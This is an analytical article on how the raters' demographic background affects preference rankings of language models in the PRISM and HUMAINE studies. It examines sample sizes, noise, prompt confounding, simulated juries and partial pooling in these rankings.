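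This analysis groups participants by region of birth. Of the 1,500 participants, 338 were born in the United States, 118 in Africa and 60 in Asia. The Asian group came from 15 countries and territories, from Kazakhstan to Indonesia, with no more than nine people born in any one of them. Only 18 participants in the whole study lived in Asia, all of them in Japan or South Korea, so at least two-thirds of the Asian-born group had moved elsewhere. The African group is more uniform, because 91 of its 118 members were born in South Africa. Another 19 were born in Nigeria, though no participant lived there. Any evidence that Africans like Mistral 7B more than other people do would therefore come mostly from English-speaking South Africans who take online surveys.

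These counts cover everyone who took the survey, but the ranking uses only the balanced subset, which contains 83% of those people. If that proportion holds in every region, the ranking for Africa is based on about 98 people and the one for Asia on about 50.

### Could chance move a model seven places?

Kirk and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 participants, which left the order of the top ten models uncertain. The African group is almost exactly the size of one of these samples, and the Asian group is half that size.

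In the balanced subset, 100 people supply about 535 conversations and 2,000 opening ratings, or 96 ratings per model. Each rating enters nearly three comparisons, so each model takes part in about 270. These comparisons are not independent, because a poor answer tends to lose to all the answers shown with it. If the models are equally good, an answer shown with three others is equally likely to beat none, one, two or three of them. The variance of its share of wins is then 5/36, compared with 1/12 for three independent comparisons, so three linked comparisons give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The 96 ratings are therefore equivalent to about 170 independent comparisons, which gives a model's win rate a margin of error of 7.5 points.

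Repeated judgments by the same person are less of a problem in PRISM than in other studies, because the average participant rated 14 different models, each only about 1.5 times.

The same arithmetic gives the precision for each of the three regions:

| Region of birth | Reported shift | Participants | Likely number in the balanced subset | Ratings per model | 95% margin on a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
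| United States | PaLM 2 down 4 | 338 | 281 | 268 | ±4.5 points |
| Africa | Mistral 7B up 7 | 118 | 98 | 94 | ±7.5 points |
| Asia | Llama 2 7B down 7 | 60 | 50 | 48 | ±10.5 points |

How many places a model moves also depends on how close the models' win rates are. Suppose the true win rates were spaced two points apart, from 70% for the best model to 30% for the worst, which roughly fits Command's 71%. If region had no effect on preferences, a mid-ranked model would still move seven or more places by chance about 2% or 3% of the time in the Asian ranking and less than 1% of the time in the African ranking. In the American ranking, it would move four or more places about 1% of the time.

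Those percentages apply to a model picked in advance, but PaLM 2, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are in the report because they moved a long way. The chance that at least one of the 21 models would move as far as they did is about one in ten for the United States, one in thirty for Africa and one in three for Asia. Across the nine regions with 50 or more participants, noise should produce about one shift of seven places or more, most likely in Asia, the Middle East or Canada, which had the fewest participants.

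If the models' win rates were only one point apart, shifts as large as the reported ones would be more likely than not in each of the three regions. The true spacing is probably uneven. Command's lead suggests a fairly wide spread overall, while the researchers' check on random samples suggests the top ten were close together. These probabilities are all rough, but the order of the three cases is fairly secure.

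Llama's fall in Asia is about as large as noise would produce. PaLM 2's fall in the United States is somewhat harder to dismiss as noise, because it comes from a much larger group. Mistral's rise in Africa is the best candidate for a real difference, but only if the models near it in the table were well separated. Shuffling the region labels among participants, as the previous section describes, would be a much better test than these estimates, and Kirk and colleagues have published the individual ratings it requires.

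Counting how many places a model moves also exaggerates some changes. PRISM included three models each from the Claude, Command, GPT and Llama 2 families. If the members of a family have similar win rates, a model from outside the family that drops from just above them to just below them loses three places, even though its win rate has barely changed.

### Religion, age and ethnicity

The main paper describes rank shifts only by region, although the survey also recorded religion, age and ethnicity. The sizes of the religious groups show how informative a ranking by religion could be.

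| Religion | Participants | Ratings per model | 95% margin on a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 762 | 605 | ±3 points |
| Christian | 487 | 387 | ±4 points |
| Agnostic | 71 | 56 | ±10 points |
| Jewish | 42 | 33 | ±13 points |
| Muslim | 31 | 25 | ±15 points |
| Buddhist | 12 | 10 | ±24 points |
| Hindu | 5 | 4 | ±37 points |

(The last two columns again assume that 83% of each group is in the balanced subset.)

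Only Christians and non-religious people are numerous enough in PRISM for a useful comparison. For one model chosen in advance, the data would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about seven percentage points between its win rates in these two groups. Between Muslims and non-religious people, the gap would have to be about 21 points for the same chance of detection. A ranking of all 21 models by Muslim participants would be mostly noise, and one by Hindu participants would be meaningless.

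The categories are also rough. Participants described their religion in 137 different ways. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these descriptions into groups, and two of the researchers checked the groupings by hand, agreeing with each other in 96% of cases. They generally counted anyone who mentioned a religion as belonging to it, so a believer and an atheist with a religious upbringing could end up in the same category.

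Religion also overlaps with region. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 94% were from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so this group included about two-thirds of PRISM's 42 Jewish participants. The group took part in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023. A distinctive Jewish ranking in PRISM might therefore reflect life in Israel during a war, and 42 people are too few to separate that effect from the effect of religion.

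Age is more promising. The smallest age group, people aged 65 or over, has 106 participants, and every other group has at least 197. The margin of error would be about eight points for the oldest group and four to six for the rest. Comparing everyone under 35 with everyone aged 55 or over would be able to detect a gap of about eight points.

Ethnicity falls in between. PRISM has 969 white participants but only 122 Black, 122 Hispanic and 95 Asian participants, so the margins range from three points to about eight. Smaller groups are hard to use at all. In some analyses the researchers merged Indigenous participants with Middle Eastern and Arab ones under "Other", a category they acknowledge has little real-world meaning. They also say PRISM is too small to test many combinations of characteristics, such as older Black women or young Christians in Latin America.

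### What different groups asked about

Even when the ranking shifts between groups by more than chance would explain, the cause may be prompt confounding rather than different preferences, because the ranking depended on what participants chose to ask about. Zephyr 7B ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set theme, and the reverse was true of Claude 2.

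Kirk and colleagues tested whether groups asked about different things. They used software that groups prompts by meaning to sort about 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, such as abortion, climate change and recipes. For each topic, they then used a regression to estimate how much gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion each changed the chance of choosing it, holding the other characteristics and the type of conversation constant.

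Of 638 coefficients for personal characteristics, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six (1%) expected by chance. Women and non-binary people asked more than men about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. People aged 55 or over asked more than those under 25 about elections and travel, and less about relationships and finding a job. Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants. Participants from nearly every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

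Groups differ, but not by much. The regressions explained on average 3% of the variation in who chose a topic, and at most 11%.

Abortion shows how far a single topic could distort a region's ranking. It was the subject of 158 conversations, which would be only about 9% of American conversations even if Americans had started all of them. If a model lost all its comparisons on abortion instead of half, its win rate among Americans would fall by about four points. It could then drop two to four places, depending on how close the models' win rates were. The true effect must be far smaller, since people from other countries also asked about abortion and no model is likely to lose every time. One topic is therefore unlikely to explain PaLM 2's fall, but the effects of several topics could add up.

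The balanced subset solves part of the problem because everyone in it held equal numbers of unguided, values and controversy conversations, so the mix of types can't differ between regions. Raters in different regions can still discuss different subjects within each type, because what counts as controversial varies from one country to another.

Kirk and colleagues reply that people from different backgrounds mostly talk about the same things. They grouped the prompts into small clusters of near-identical questions and measured how diverse the participants in each cluster were. In 84% of the clusters, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample. One cluster, which asked whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People disagreed about the answers even when their prompts were the same.

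This makes it unlikely that prompts explain everything, but it doesn't settle whether they explain the regional shifts. A group can take part in every topic and still ask about some of them twice as often as other groups do. Disagreement among people who asked the same question is evidence of differences between individuals, but not between regions. The PRISM paper says only that the overlap eases "some concern".

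PRISM is too small to fix this by comparing groups within a single topic. Religion and spirituality was one of its larger topics, with 441 conversations. If African-born participants started a proportional share of these, they started about 35, which would give each model about six ratings from this group.

### What later researchers did with the ratings

A rank shift shows which model moved up in a group's ranking, but not what the group liked about it. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to infer the reasons from the raters' choices. Their method produces a "constitution", a short list of written principles such as "select the more polite output".

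1. A language model looks at one pair of answers at a time, together with the human's choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each surviving principle to the whole dataset. For every pair, it records which answer the principle favours or that the principle is irrelevant.
4. The method discards principles that do not help to predict the human choices, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The best of the remaining principles form the constitution.

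To test whether a constitution captures real preferences, the researchers reversed all the human choices in a set of 648 comparisons. They extracted principles from half of the set and tested them on the other half. A language model agreed with the reversed choices 34% of the time without the constitution and 61% of the time with it.

Findeis and colleagues apply the method to PRISM to help interpret differences in preferences between groups. A list of principles, or constitution, can stay useful longer than a list of models, since a group that prefers direct answers may still prefer them after every chatbot from 2023 has gone. But the method still has both of PRISM's weaknesses. Two random halves of the same group could easily produce different constitutions, and a principle drawn from conversations about abortion may reflect the topic more than the people who raised it. A good check would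 be whether each group's constitution predicts its own members' held-out choices better than another group's constitution does.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, use 7,990 of PRISM's opening turns to study whether people judge closely related models differently from unrelated ones. They do not split the raters by background. After adjusting for each model's average rating, a participant's ratings of two models on the same screen had a correlation of 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for different sizes of the same model, and 0.14 for unrelated models. In 25 opening turns, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 gave exactly the same answer.

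This suggests a simple check on Llama's fall in Asia, because PRISM also included two larger Llama 2 models. If Asian-born participants disliked something about the Llama style, all three models should have dropped in that group's ranking. If only the smallest dropped, noise becomes a more likely explanation, though not the only one, since that model may have had faults of its own.

Bakshi and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling participants, and the intervals are wide even with all 1,396 raters. For example, they estimate that comparisons between two versions of a model are 1.30 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, with an interval of 0.77 to 2.10. PRISM had only two such pairs of models. An analysis of particular pairs within a single region would have far less data.

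Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, for a second study, *PRISM-X*, two years after the first. The researchers used the original ratings to train two versions of a Llama model, one on everyone's pooled preferences and one that also learned to adapt to each individual. Participants compared these two with the ordinary Llama model and with a model whose prompt described the user. Each person talked to all four in four rounds of conversation, without knowing which was which.

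This design suits small groups much better. If people from every region returned at the same rate, the study had about 21 Asian-born participants, who would supply 84 comparisons for each pair of models over four rounds. In PRISM, about 50 Asian-born participants supplied only about seven comparisons per pair, because their comparisons were spread across 210 pairs. With 21 people, the margin of error would still be wide, but their preferences between two particular models would at least be measurable.

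The main findings of PRISM-X concern individuals, not demographic groups. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individually adapted model was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. The fourth model's prompt gave basic facts about each participant, such as age, gender and employment. For some participants, it also included a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings, which made minimal difference.

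If people had strong, stable differences in taste, adapting to each person should have helped more. But this evidence is indirect. PRISM's participants gave an average of about 49 ratings each, which may be too few to learn a person's tastes. Training on pooled preferences can also capture some differences between people, because those who ask similar questions may like similar answers.

PRISM-X also tested whether a language model could stand in for missing raters in small groups. GPT-4o repeated the whole experiment in the role of each participant. It recovered the broad order of the four models, but its individual judgments matched those of the real participants much less closely than people's judgments matched their own. The simulated participants were also far more alike than the real ones. Adding simulated Muslims or Hindus to PRISM would therefore enlarge those groups without showing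 what their real members prefer.

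## PRISM: what happens when one group chooses the model for another

A rank shift of several places doesn't show whether anyone would be worse off. If Americans rank PaLM 2 four places lower than everyone else does, but both groups have the same favourite, the difference doesn't matter to a company that offers only that favourite. Kirk and colleagues therefore used PRISM for a more practical test. They asked how satisfied people outside a sample of raters would be with the model that the sample picked as best.

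PRISM describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would train models on feedback from different groups, such as 100 American men, and then measure how much other groups, such as American women, like the results. It instead uses simulated juries of raters to choose among its 21 existing models, which takes fewer resources.

### How the simulation works

The simulation uses PRISM's census-matched samples of 230 Americans and 243 Britons, one country at a time.

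1. Draw a jury at random. Four kinds of jury come from the whole national sample and have 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Three more have 100 members who are all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. The draws are with replacement, so one person can fill several seats.
2. Average each juror's opening-turn ratings of each model, then average the results across the jurors who saw that model. The model with the highest mean wins.
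3. Impose the winner on a target population: the whole national sample, its non-male members, its non-white members or its members under 45. The target population's own mean rating of the winner measures its satisfaction, or "welfare".
4. Repeat with new juries, to find how often each kind of jury produces each level of welfare.

Kirk and colleagues also ran the simulation with a second measure, the choice rate, which is how often a person rated a model highest in the conversations where it appeared. It doesn't depend on how generously people score with the slider.

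Small juries provide very few ratings of each model because participants typically rated only some of the models. A jury of 100 contains about 63 people who rated any given model, and a jury of ten contains about six.

### Comparing two kinds of jury

Kirk and colleagues compare juries by first-order stochastic dominance. One kind of jury dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare, and more likely to reach some levels. Equivalently, if F(t) is the probability that welfare is t or lower, the dominant jury's F(t) is never higher than the other's and is lower for some t.

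Suppose a population gives three models mean ratings of 70, 65 and 50, and three kinds of jury choose them with these invented probabilities:

| Jury | Picks the 70-point model | Picks the 65-point model | Picks the 50-point model | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 66.5 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 64.5 |
| C | 70% | 10% | 20% | 65.5 |

Jury A dominates jury B because it is more likely to reach 70 points (60% against 50%) and 65 points (90% against 80%). Neither A nor C dominates the other. C picks both the best model and the worst model more often, so the choice between them depends on how much risk people will accept. When one jury dominates another, everyone who wants higher ratings should prefer it. But dominance doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which could be only a hundredth of a point.

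### What the juries chose

In the American sample, smaller juries picked worse models more often, and larger juries appeared to dominate smaller ones.

Representative juries of 100 dominated all-male juries of 100, both for the sample as a whole and for its non-male members, who were all women because the census matching had removed non-binary participants. Men make up about half of the sample, so anything they gained from choosing alone was smaller than what women lost.

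All-white juries appeared to do better than representative juries for the American sample as a whole, but they left non-white people worse off.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of a population is white and rates model A at 70 and model B at 64, while the other 30% rates A at 60 and B at 66. A leads by 2.4 points overall but by 6 among white people. A jury of 100 is more likely to pick A when its lead is larger. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an all-white jury picks A about 91% of the time and a representative jury about 70%. Compared with the representative jury, the all-white jury raises average welfare by half a point but lowers it by 1.2 points for non-white people, who prefer B.

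Kirk and colleagues repeated the simulation with the British sample. In another check, they filled in the missing third of the ratings with predictions based on the ratings people gave. They describe the results of both checks, and those from the choice rate, as qualitatively similar. The British check is the most informative of the three because it uses different people. The predicted ratings come from the same people, so they can't make the sample more representative. The paper shows all the effect sizes in plots and gives none in rating points in the text.

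### The favourite that wins 45% of the time

The model the American sample chose most often had a choice rate of only 45%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that whichever model a company picks, most participants will prefer a different one.

The 45% is better than it sounds, because each answer usually had three rivals on the screen. If all four were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to four answers, a model of strength s comes first against three rivals of strength 1 with probability s / (s + 3), which equals 45% when s is about 2.45. Such a model would beat any single rival in 2.45 / 3.45, or 71%, of direct comparisons, which happens to be Command's average win rate in the full dataset. Against all 20 rivals at once, it would come first about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a model chosen at random.

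The choice rate also counts answers rather than people, so it can't show how many people have a different favourite. A model that someone picks in only 45% of the conversations where it appears may still be their favourite, if they pick every other model less often.

So no model gives the best answer every time, even for the average member of the group that likes it most. That alone doesn't show that different groups need different models.

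### How much a wrong choice costs

A jury's mistake matters more when the models are further apart. The table below gives the chance that a representative jury picks the worse of two models, and the resulting average loss in rating points. It again assumes a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible because ratings spread evenly across the whole slider would have a standard deviation of 29.

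| Jury size | Models 1 point apart | Models 5 points apart | Models 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% wrong, 0.5 points lost | 36% wrong, 1.8 lost | 24% wrong, 2.4 lost |
| 20 | 46% wrong, 0.5 lost | 31% wrong, 1.5 lost | 15% wrong, 1.5 lost |
| 50 | 44% wrong, 0.4 lost | 21% wrong, 1.1 lost | 5% wrong, 0.5 lost |
| 100 | 41% wrong, 0.4 lost | 13% wrong, 0.7 lost | 1% wrong, 0.1 lost |

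When two models are almost tied, a jury of 100 people chooses the worse one nearly half the time, but loses little by doing so. It rarely chooses wrongly when the gap is large, so with only two candidates it never loses more than about 0.8 points on average. That maximum rises with more candidates. If all 20 rivals were tied five points behind the best model, the jury would choose wrongly about 60% of the time and lose three points on average.

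For comparison, Kirk and colleagues estimate that a refusal lowers an answer's rating by about nine points and that ending with a question raises it by 2.6. In 44 cases, a rater saw identical answers from different models on the same screen and scored them 5.8 points apart on average, though the median difference was one point. A loss of half a point is too small for a user to notice in a single conversation.

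The top ten models in PRISM seem to be close together, so a change of winner probably makes little difference to the average person. But the gap between two models can be larger within each group than it is overall. In the invented example above, the two models are 2.4 points apart overall, yet each group favours a different one by six points.

### How many people each comparison rests on

An estimate of a group's loss is only as certain as that group's ratings of the models. The table below gives estimates of these numbers, assuming that half of the American sample are women, 45% are under 45 and a third are non-white, and that a sixth of the British sample is non-white.

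| Target population | People | People who rated any one model | 95% margin on the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 230 | 146 | ±6 points |
| American women | about 115 | 73 | ±8 points |
| Americans under 45 | about 104 | 66 | ±9 points |
| Non-white Americans | about 77 | 49 | ±10 points |
| Non-white Britons | about 40 | 25 | ±14 points |

(The margins treat the two models' raters as separate people. Many people rated both, so the true margins are probably a little narrower.)

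These margins are much larger than most of the losses calculated above. The simulation doesn't include this uncertainty, because it draws new juries each time but keeps each target population's ratings fixed. Drawing more juries makes the distributions smoother but doesn't make the underlying ratings more accurate. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they found could come from noise in these small groups.

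The comparison also has a built-in bias towards representative juries. Suppose the researchers had split the American sample by coin toss instead of by gender. By chance alone, the gap between two models in one half would typically differ by about three points from the gap in the whole sample. If that half had a different favourite, that model would by definition have a lower mean rating in the whole sample than the overall favourite. Juries from that half would then look worse than representative ones, even though its members were chosen at random.

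Chance could explain the all-white result in a similar way. If the white majority happens to prefer the overall favourite by a wider margin than average, all-white juries will choose it more often. The margin among non-white people must then be narrower than average, and they may even prefer another model.

Shuffling the demographic labels, as in the test for rank shifts, would show how often random groups of the same size produce equally large losses. The researchers should also use different people's ratings to choose the model and to evaluate it. At present, the same ratings from women help a representative jury choose a model and then measure how much women like it, an advantage that all-male juries lack. Until someone runs these checks, the finding that small juries choose worse models is much more secure than the findings about gender and ethnicity.

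### Counting points instead of places

Despite these problems, welfare is a better measure of a ranking change than the number of places moved. If R(m) is a group's mean rating of model m, the cost to that group of someone else's choice is

loss = R(the group's favourite) − R(the model chosen for it)

The loss is zero when the group gets its favourite model, however much the rest of the ranking changes. If the group gets its second choice instead, the loss is close to zero when the top two are nearly tied, but it can be ten points when the gap between them is large. Rank shifts count a one-place change near the top, which affects what people use, the same as one near the bottom, which usually doesn't.

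But noise inflates this measure too. If 77 people liked all 21 models equally, one model would still get the highest mean rating by chance, and the group would appear to lose about seven points if anyone else chose its model. Using some of the group's ratings to find its favourite and the rest to calculate the loss removes this bias.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, put a similar idea into a general theory. They assume each person gives fixed weights to the features of an answer, so a person's welfare is the weighted sum of the features a model tends to deliver. A welfare of zero means the model does no better for that person than choosing between two answers at random. A developer can then look for the model with the highest total welfare while limiting the harm to any group.

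The theory also shows that when the model is chosen by mean rating, a juror can gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who rates a favourite 100 and everything else 1 moves the averages more than someone who rates the same models 70 and 60. Wojtowicz and colleagues prevent this by counting only which of two answers each person prefers. PRISM's participants were not voting on which model other people would get, so they didn't have that reason to exaggerate. But people who naturally use the ends of the slider have the same extra influence, so the choice rate is a useful check.

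### Training a model on a representative panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, came closer to the ideal experiment by training new models on the ratings of selected PRISM participants. They chose 145 raters, who did not have to be American, using a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies. As a group, the raters matched the American adult population in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

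The researchers trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on the panel's preferences alone, on everyone's preferences, and on everyone's preferences weighted by each person's chance of selection. They compared the models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had produced in an earlier study. The models trained on the panel's preferences alone consistently ranked first, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one. The differences grew with model size.

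In this experiment, a small representative panel was more useful than the whole pool, so the mix of raters can matter more than their number. But the main experiments used only one panel, and another draw might give a different result. And because Sana and colleagues measured agreement with written principles, they can't say whether women or non-white Americans would prefer the panel's model. Answering that would require members of each group who took no part in the training to compare the models.

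## HUMAINE: rankings by age, ethnicity and political affiliation

PRISM recruited people by country and sorted them into other groups afterwards, which left some of those groups very small. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues chose the groups to compare in advance and recruited for each one separately. They ranked 28 models from 2025 and found that age affected the ranking more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places.

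All three authors work for Prolific, the company through which PRISM found its participants. Prolific sells access to raters of specified backgrounds and advertises HUMAINE's method as the one it uses in its paid custom evaluations, so a finding that raters' backgrounds matter is good for its business. Outsiders can check the finding, though, because the company has published the votes.

### Conversations and pairings

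HUMAINE has 22 recruitment strata, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in Britain and the United States. Six are age bands, three in each country (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over). Eight are ethnic groups, four in each country. The other eight are political groups: Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States, and supporters of five parties in Britain.

Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, with a median of six. The software sent every message to both models so that the participant wouldn't end up comparing two different discussions. The participant then chose the better model, or a tie, on each of four criteria (task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety) and overall. The rankings in this section use the overall choice unless stated otherwise.

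Participants earned £9 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes. A small language model checked for lazy or repetitive messages, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample.

Each stratum had its own tournament, run with a version of TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games. TrueSkill estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, updates both after every vote, and then picks a pair whose result is hard to predict. This adaptive pairing makes each vote more informative. If one model beats another in 90% of comparisons, a vote between them provides only 36% as much information about the gap in their strengths as a vote between equally strong models.

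The drawback is that raw win rates become almost useless. Good models are mostly compared with other good models, which pulls every model's win rate towards 50%, and a model's opponents can differ from one stratum to the next. HUMAINE therefore needs a statistical model to produce any ranking.

### How many people and how many comparisons

Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants and 119,890 judgments. Each comparison produces five judgments, so there were 23,978 comparisons. They also report between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of the 22 strata, which would add up to between 40,656 and 57,992, more than the overall total.

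Both sets of figures can be right because the strata overlap. A vote by a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat counts in three of them. On average, each comparison counts in 1.7 to 2.4 strata.

That average should be close to three if the researchers knew every rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The six age strata can hold at most 15,816 comparisons in total, or two-thirds of all comparisons, so at least a third seem to have no age label. When a characteristic is missing, the statistical model sets its effect to zero, which makes the effects of age, ethnicity and politics harder to separate. If Hispanic raters are younger than average and some of their ages are missing, the estimated effect of ethnicity will include part of any preference young people share.

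The number of different people is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, called DIVERSE, had 27 models and, according to Petrova and colleagues, 21,352 participants. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a blog post about the same release, gives 21,352 as the number of completed feedback forms. Participants could take part once for each stratum they belonged to and could return for later batches, so 23,404 may be a count of sessions. This uncertainty matters little for precision, because even if everyone had judged three pairs, with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments, the design effect would be only 1.2.

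### From votes to skill scores

HUMAINE combines the Bradley–Terry model with Davidson's treatment of ties and adds an effect for each group the rater belongs to. It predicts a single comparison in four steps:

1. Every model has a baseline skill, θ. The skills of the 28 models add up to zero.
2. Every group has an adjustment, u, which raises or lowers a particular model's skill for raters in that group. The adjustments on each axis average zero, so they measure how far a group departs from the average preference.
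3. For a given rater, the model adds up the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics and multiplies the sum by 1/√3, or 0.577. This keeps the combined effect of three axes on the same scale as the effect of one.
4. The difference between the two models' adjusted skills is model A's advantage, η. The probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio e^η to ν to e^(−η), where ν controls how common ties are.

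If ν is zero, there are no ties and step 4 becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, except that a gap of one unit here equals two units on the first section's logarithmic scale.

Here is a comparison with invented numbers, judged by a young Asian American Democrat.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline skill | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Adjustment for Americans aged 18–34 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Adjustment for Asian Americans | +0.02 | −0.01 |
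| Adjustment for Democrats | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Sum of the adjustments | +0.14 | −0.09 |

Model A leads by 0.10 on baseline skill and by 0.23 on the adjustments, so

η = 0.10 + 0.577 × 0.23 = 0.233

Setting ν to 0.22 makes evenly matched models tie about 10% of the time, as they did in HUMAINE. The three terms are then 1.262 for a win by A, 0.22 for a tie and 0.792 for a win by B, for a total of 2.274. Dividing each term by this total gives A a 55.5% chance of winning, 9.7% of tying and 34.8% of losing. If ties count as half-wins, A's win rate is 60.3%.

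If the rater is instead over 55, with the same ethnicity and politics, and the age adjustments are −0.15 for A and +0.10 for B, A's advantage becomes 0.10 − 0.577 × 0.27, or −0.056. A's win rate falls to 47.5%, so the change in age alone makes B the more likely favourite.

The overall ranking uses post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the real population instead of its share of the sample. In the example, if 30% of adults are under 35 and 37% are 55 or over, the age adjustments nearly cancel out, and A's overall win rate is 54%. On a website where 80% of voters were under 35 and the rest were 35 to 54, A's win rate would be nearly 60%.

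Petrova and colleagues take their weights from census data. Neither country's census asks which party people support, so the political weights must come from another source. The weights also can't correct for differences between the raters in a group and the rest of that group. For example, people over 55 who take paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than others their age.

Finally, the researchers turn the skills into a score for each model, which is the expected number of points it would earn from one comparison with each of the other 27, counting a tie as half a point. They repeat the calculation for many sets of skills that are consistent with the votes. A model's probability of being the best is the share of these sets in which it has the highest score.

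### How partial pooling limits the adjustments

With 28 models and 22 groups, HUMAINE has to estimate 616 adjustments for each question. If it estimated each from one group's votes alone, many would be large by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by shrinking the estimates towards zero.

The amount of shrinkage depends on a parameter, τ, which measures how much the groups on an axis typically differ. Each axis has its own τ for each question, which the statistical model estimates from the votes. If age groups differ consistently on many AI models, τ for age is large and the age adjustments stay large, whereas ethnicity adjustments shrink almost to zero if ethnic groups differ no more than chance would explain, because τ for ethnicity is then small.

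HUMAINE's prior for τ, the assumption made before using any votes, is an exponential distribution with a rate of 12, so τ averages 1/12, or 0.083. At that average, after the scaling in step 3, a typical adjustment would change a model's win rate against an equal opponent by about two percentage points. The prior leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the typical change is above about six points, so strong evidence of larger differences can easily outweigh it.

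The table below shows roughly how this works. It assumes that a model has 160 comparisons in a stratum, about average for HUMAINE, so its win rate there has a standard error of about 3.8 points. "Spread" means the standard deviation between groups.

| Real spread between groups | Weight on the group's own votes | What remains of a 10-point lead | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
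| 2 points | 22% | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 points | 39% | 3.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 4 points | 53% | 5.3 points | 2.9 points |

The calculation treats one group at a time and assumes the real spread is known. HUMAINE has to estimate everything together, but there too, a striking result in one group has almost no effect on that group's ranking when the groups on an axis barely differ.

### Which models moved

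Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. This is the probability that it has the highest average, given the census weights and the other assumptions, not the share of people who prefer it. DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok.

The mean rank shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium is the main example of an age difference:

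| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| Britain | 2nd | 10th |

Between younger and older raters, the model fell four places in the United States and eight in Britain. Comparing young Americans with older Britons would show a larger fall, from first to tenth, but would mix the effects of age and country. Gemini rose with age instead, ranking first among the older groups in both countries.

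Young Americans therefore had a different favourite from the population as a whole. But the gap between Magistral and Gemini in that group may be small, because the models just below the top two had overlapping intervals even in the full sample.

Magistral's rankings on the other questions suggest one possible reason for its fall. In the full sample it ranked second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust and safety. If older people care less about how smoothly a conversation flows and more about whether the answers are right, they would rank Magistral lower even if they agreed with younger people about each of its qualities. One way to test this is to check whether the rankings on each question also change with age.

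### Could noise produce these shifts?

The 28 models form 378 pairs. If comparisons had been spread evenly, each stratum would have supplied only five to seven per pair. Adaptive pairing gives more comparisons to closely matched models and fewer to lopsided pairs. When Khalaf and colleagues later reused the votes, they kept only 15 models so that each group would have enough connected comparisons.

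Each model took part in an average of 132 to 188 comparisons per stratum, so its win rate has a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, neighbours would be 1.1 points apart. If every group also had identical preferences and the researchers ranked the models separately in each stratum, without partial pooling, noise alone would move a model by an average of 2.5 to 3 places. This is about as large as the shift HUMAINE reports for age.

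However, HUMAINE's rankings use partial pooling, so this comparison is too harsh. If all age groups had the same preferences, τ for age would probably be small, and pooling would remove most of the noise from the age rankings. How much noise remained would depend on how close the models really are. Petrova and colleagues describe many of the lower-ranked models as statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny adjustment can make such models swap places.

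The shift for age is about twice as large as for ethnicity or politics, and differences in sample size can't explain the gap. The largest stratum has 1.43 times as many comparisons as the smallest, so standard errors in the smallest should be only about 19% larger, and noise therefore affects all three axes to a similar degree. This is a good argument that age matters more than ethnicity or politics.

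But partial pooling exaggerates how much more one axis varies than another. An axis with a larger τ is shrunk less, so it keeps more of its noise as well as more of its real differences. In the table above, a real spread of three points produces estimates that spread by 1.9 points, while a real spread of two points produces estimates that spread by 0.9. If those were the figures for age and ethnicity, age would vary 1.5 times as much as ethnicity but appear to vary about twice as much. Pooling would be unlikely to put the axes in the wrong order unless their real spreads were nearly equal.

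The shifts of 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics are too close to show which divides raters more. In its post about the earlier release, Prolific described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. Politics has the slightly larger shift in the published version, which added only one model and about 2,600 comparisons.

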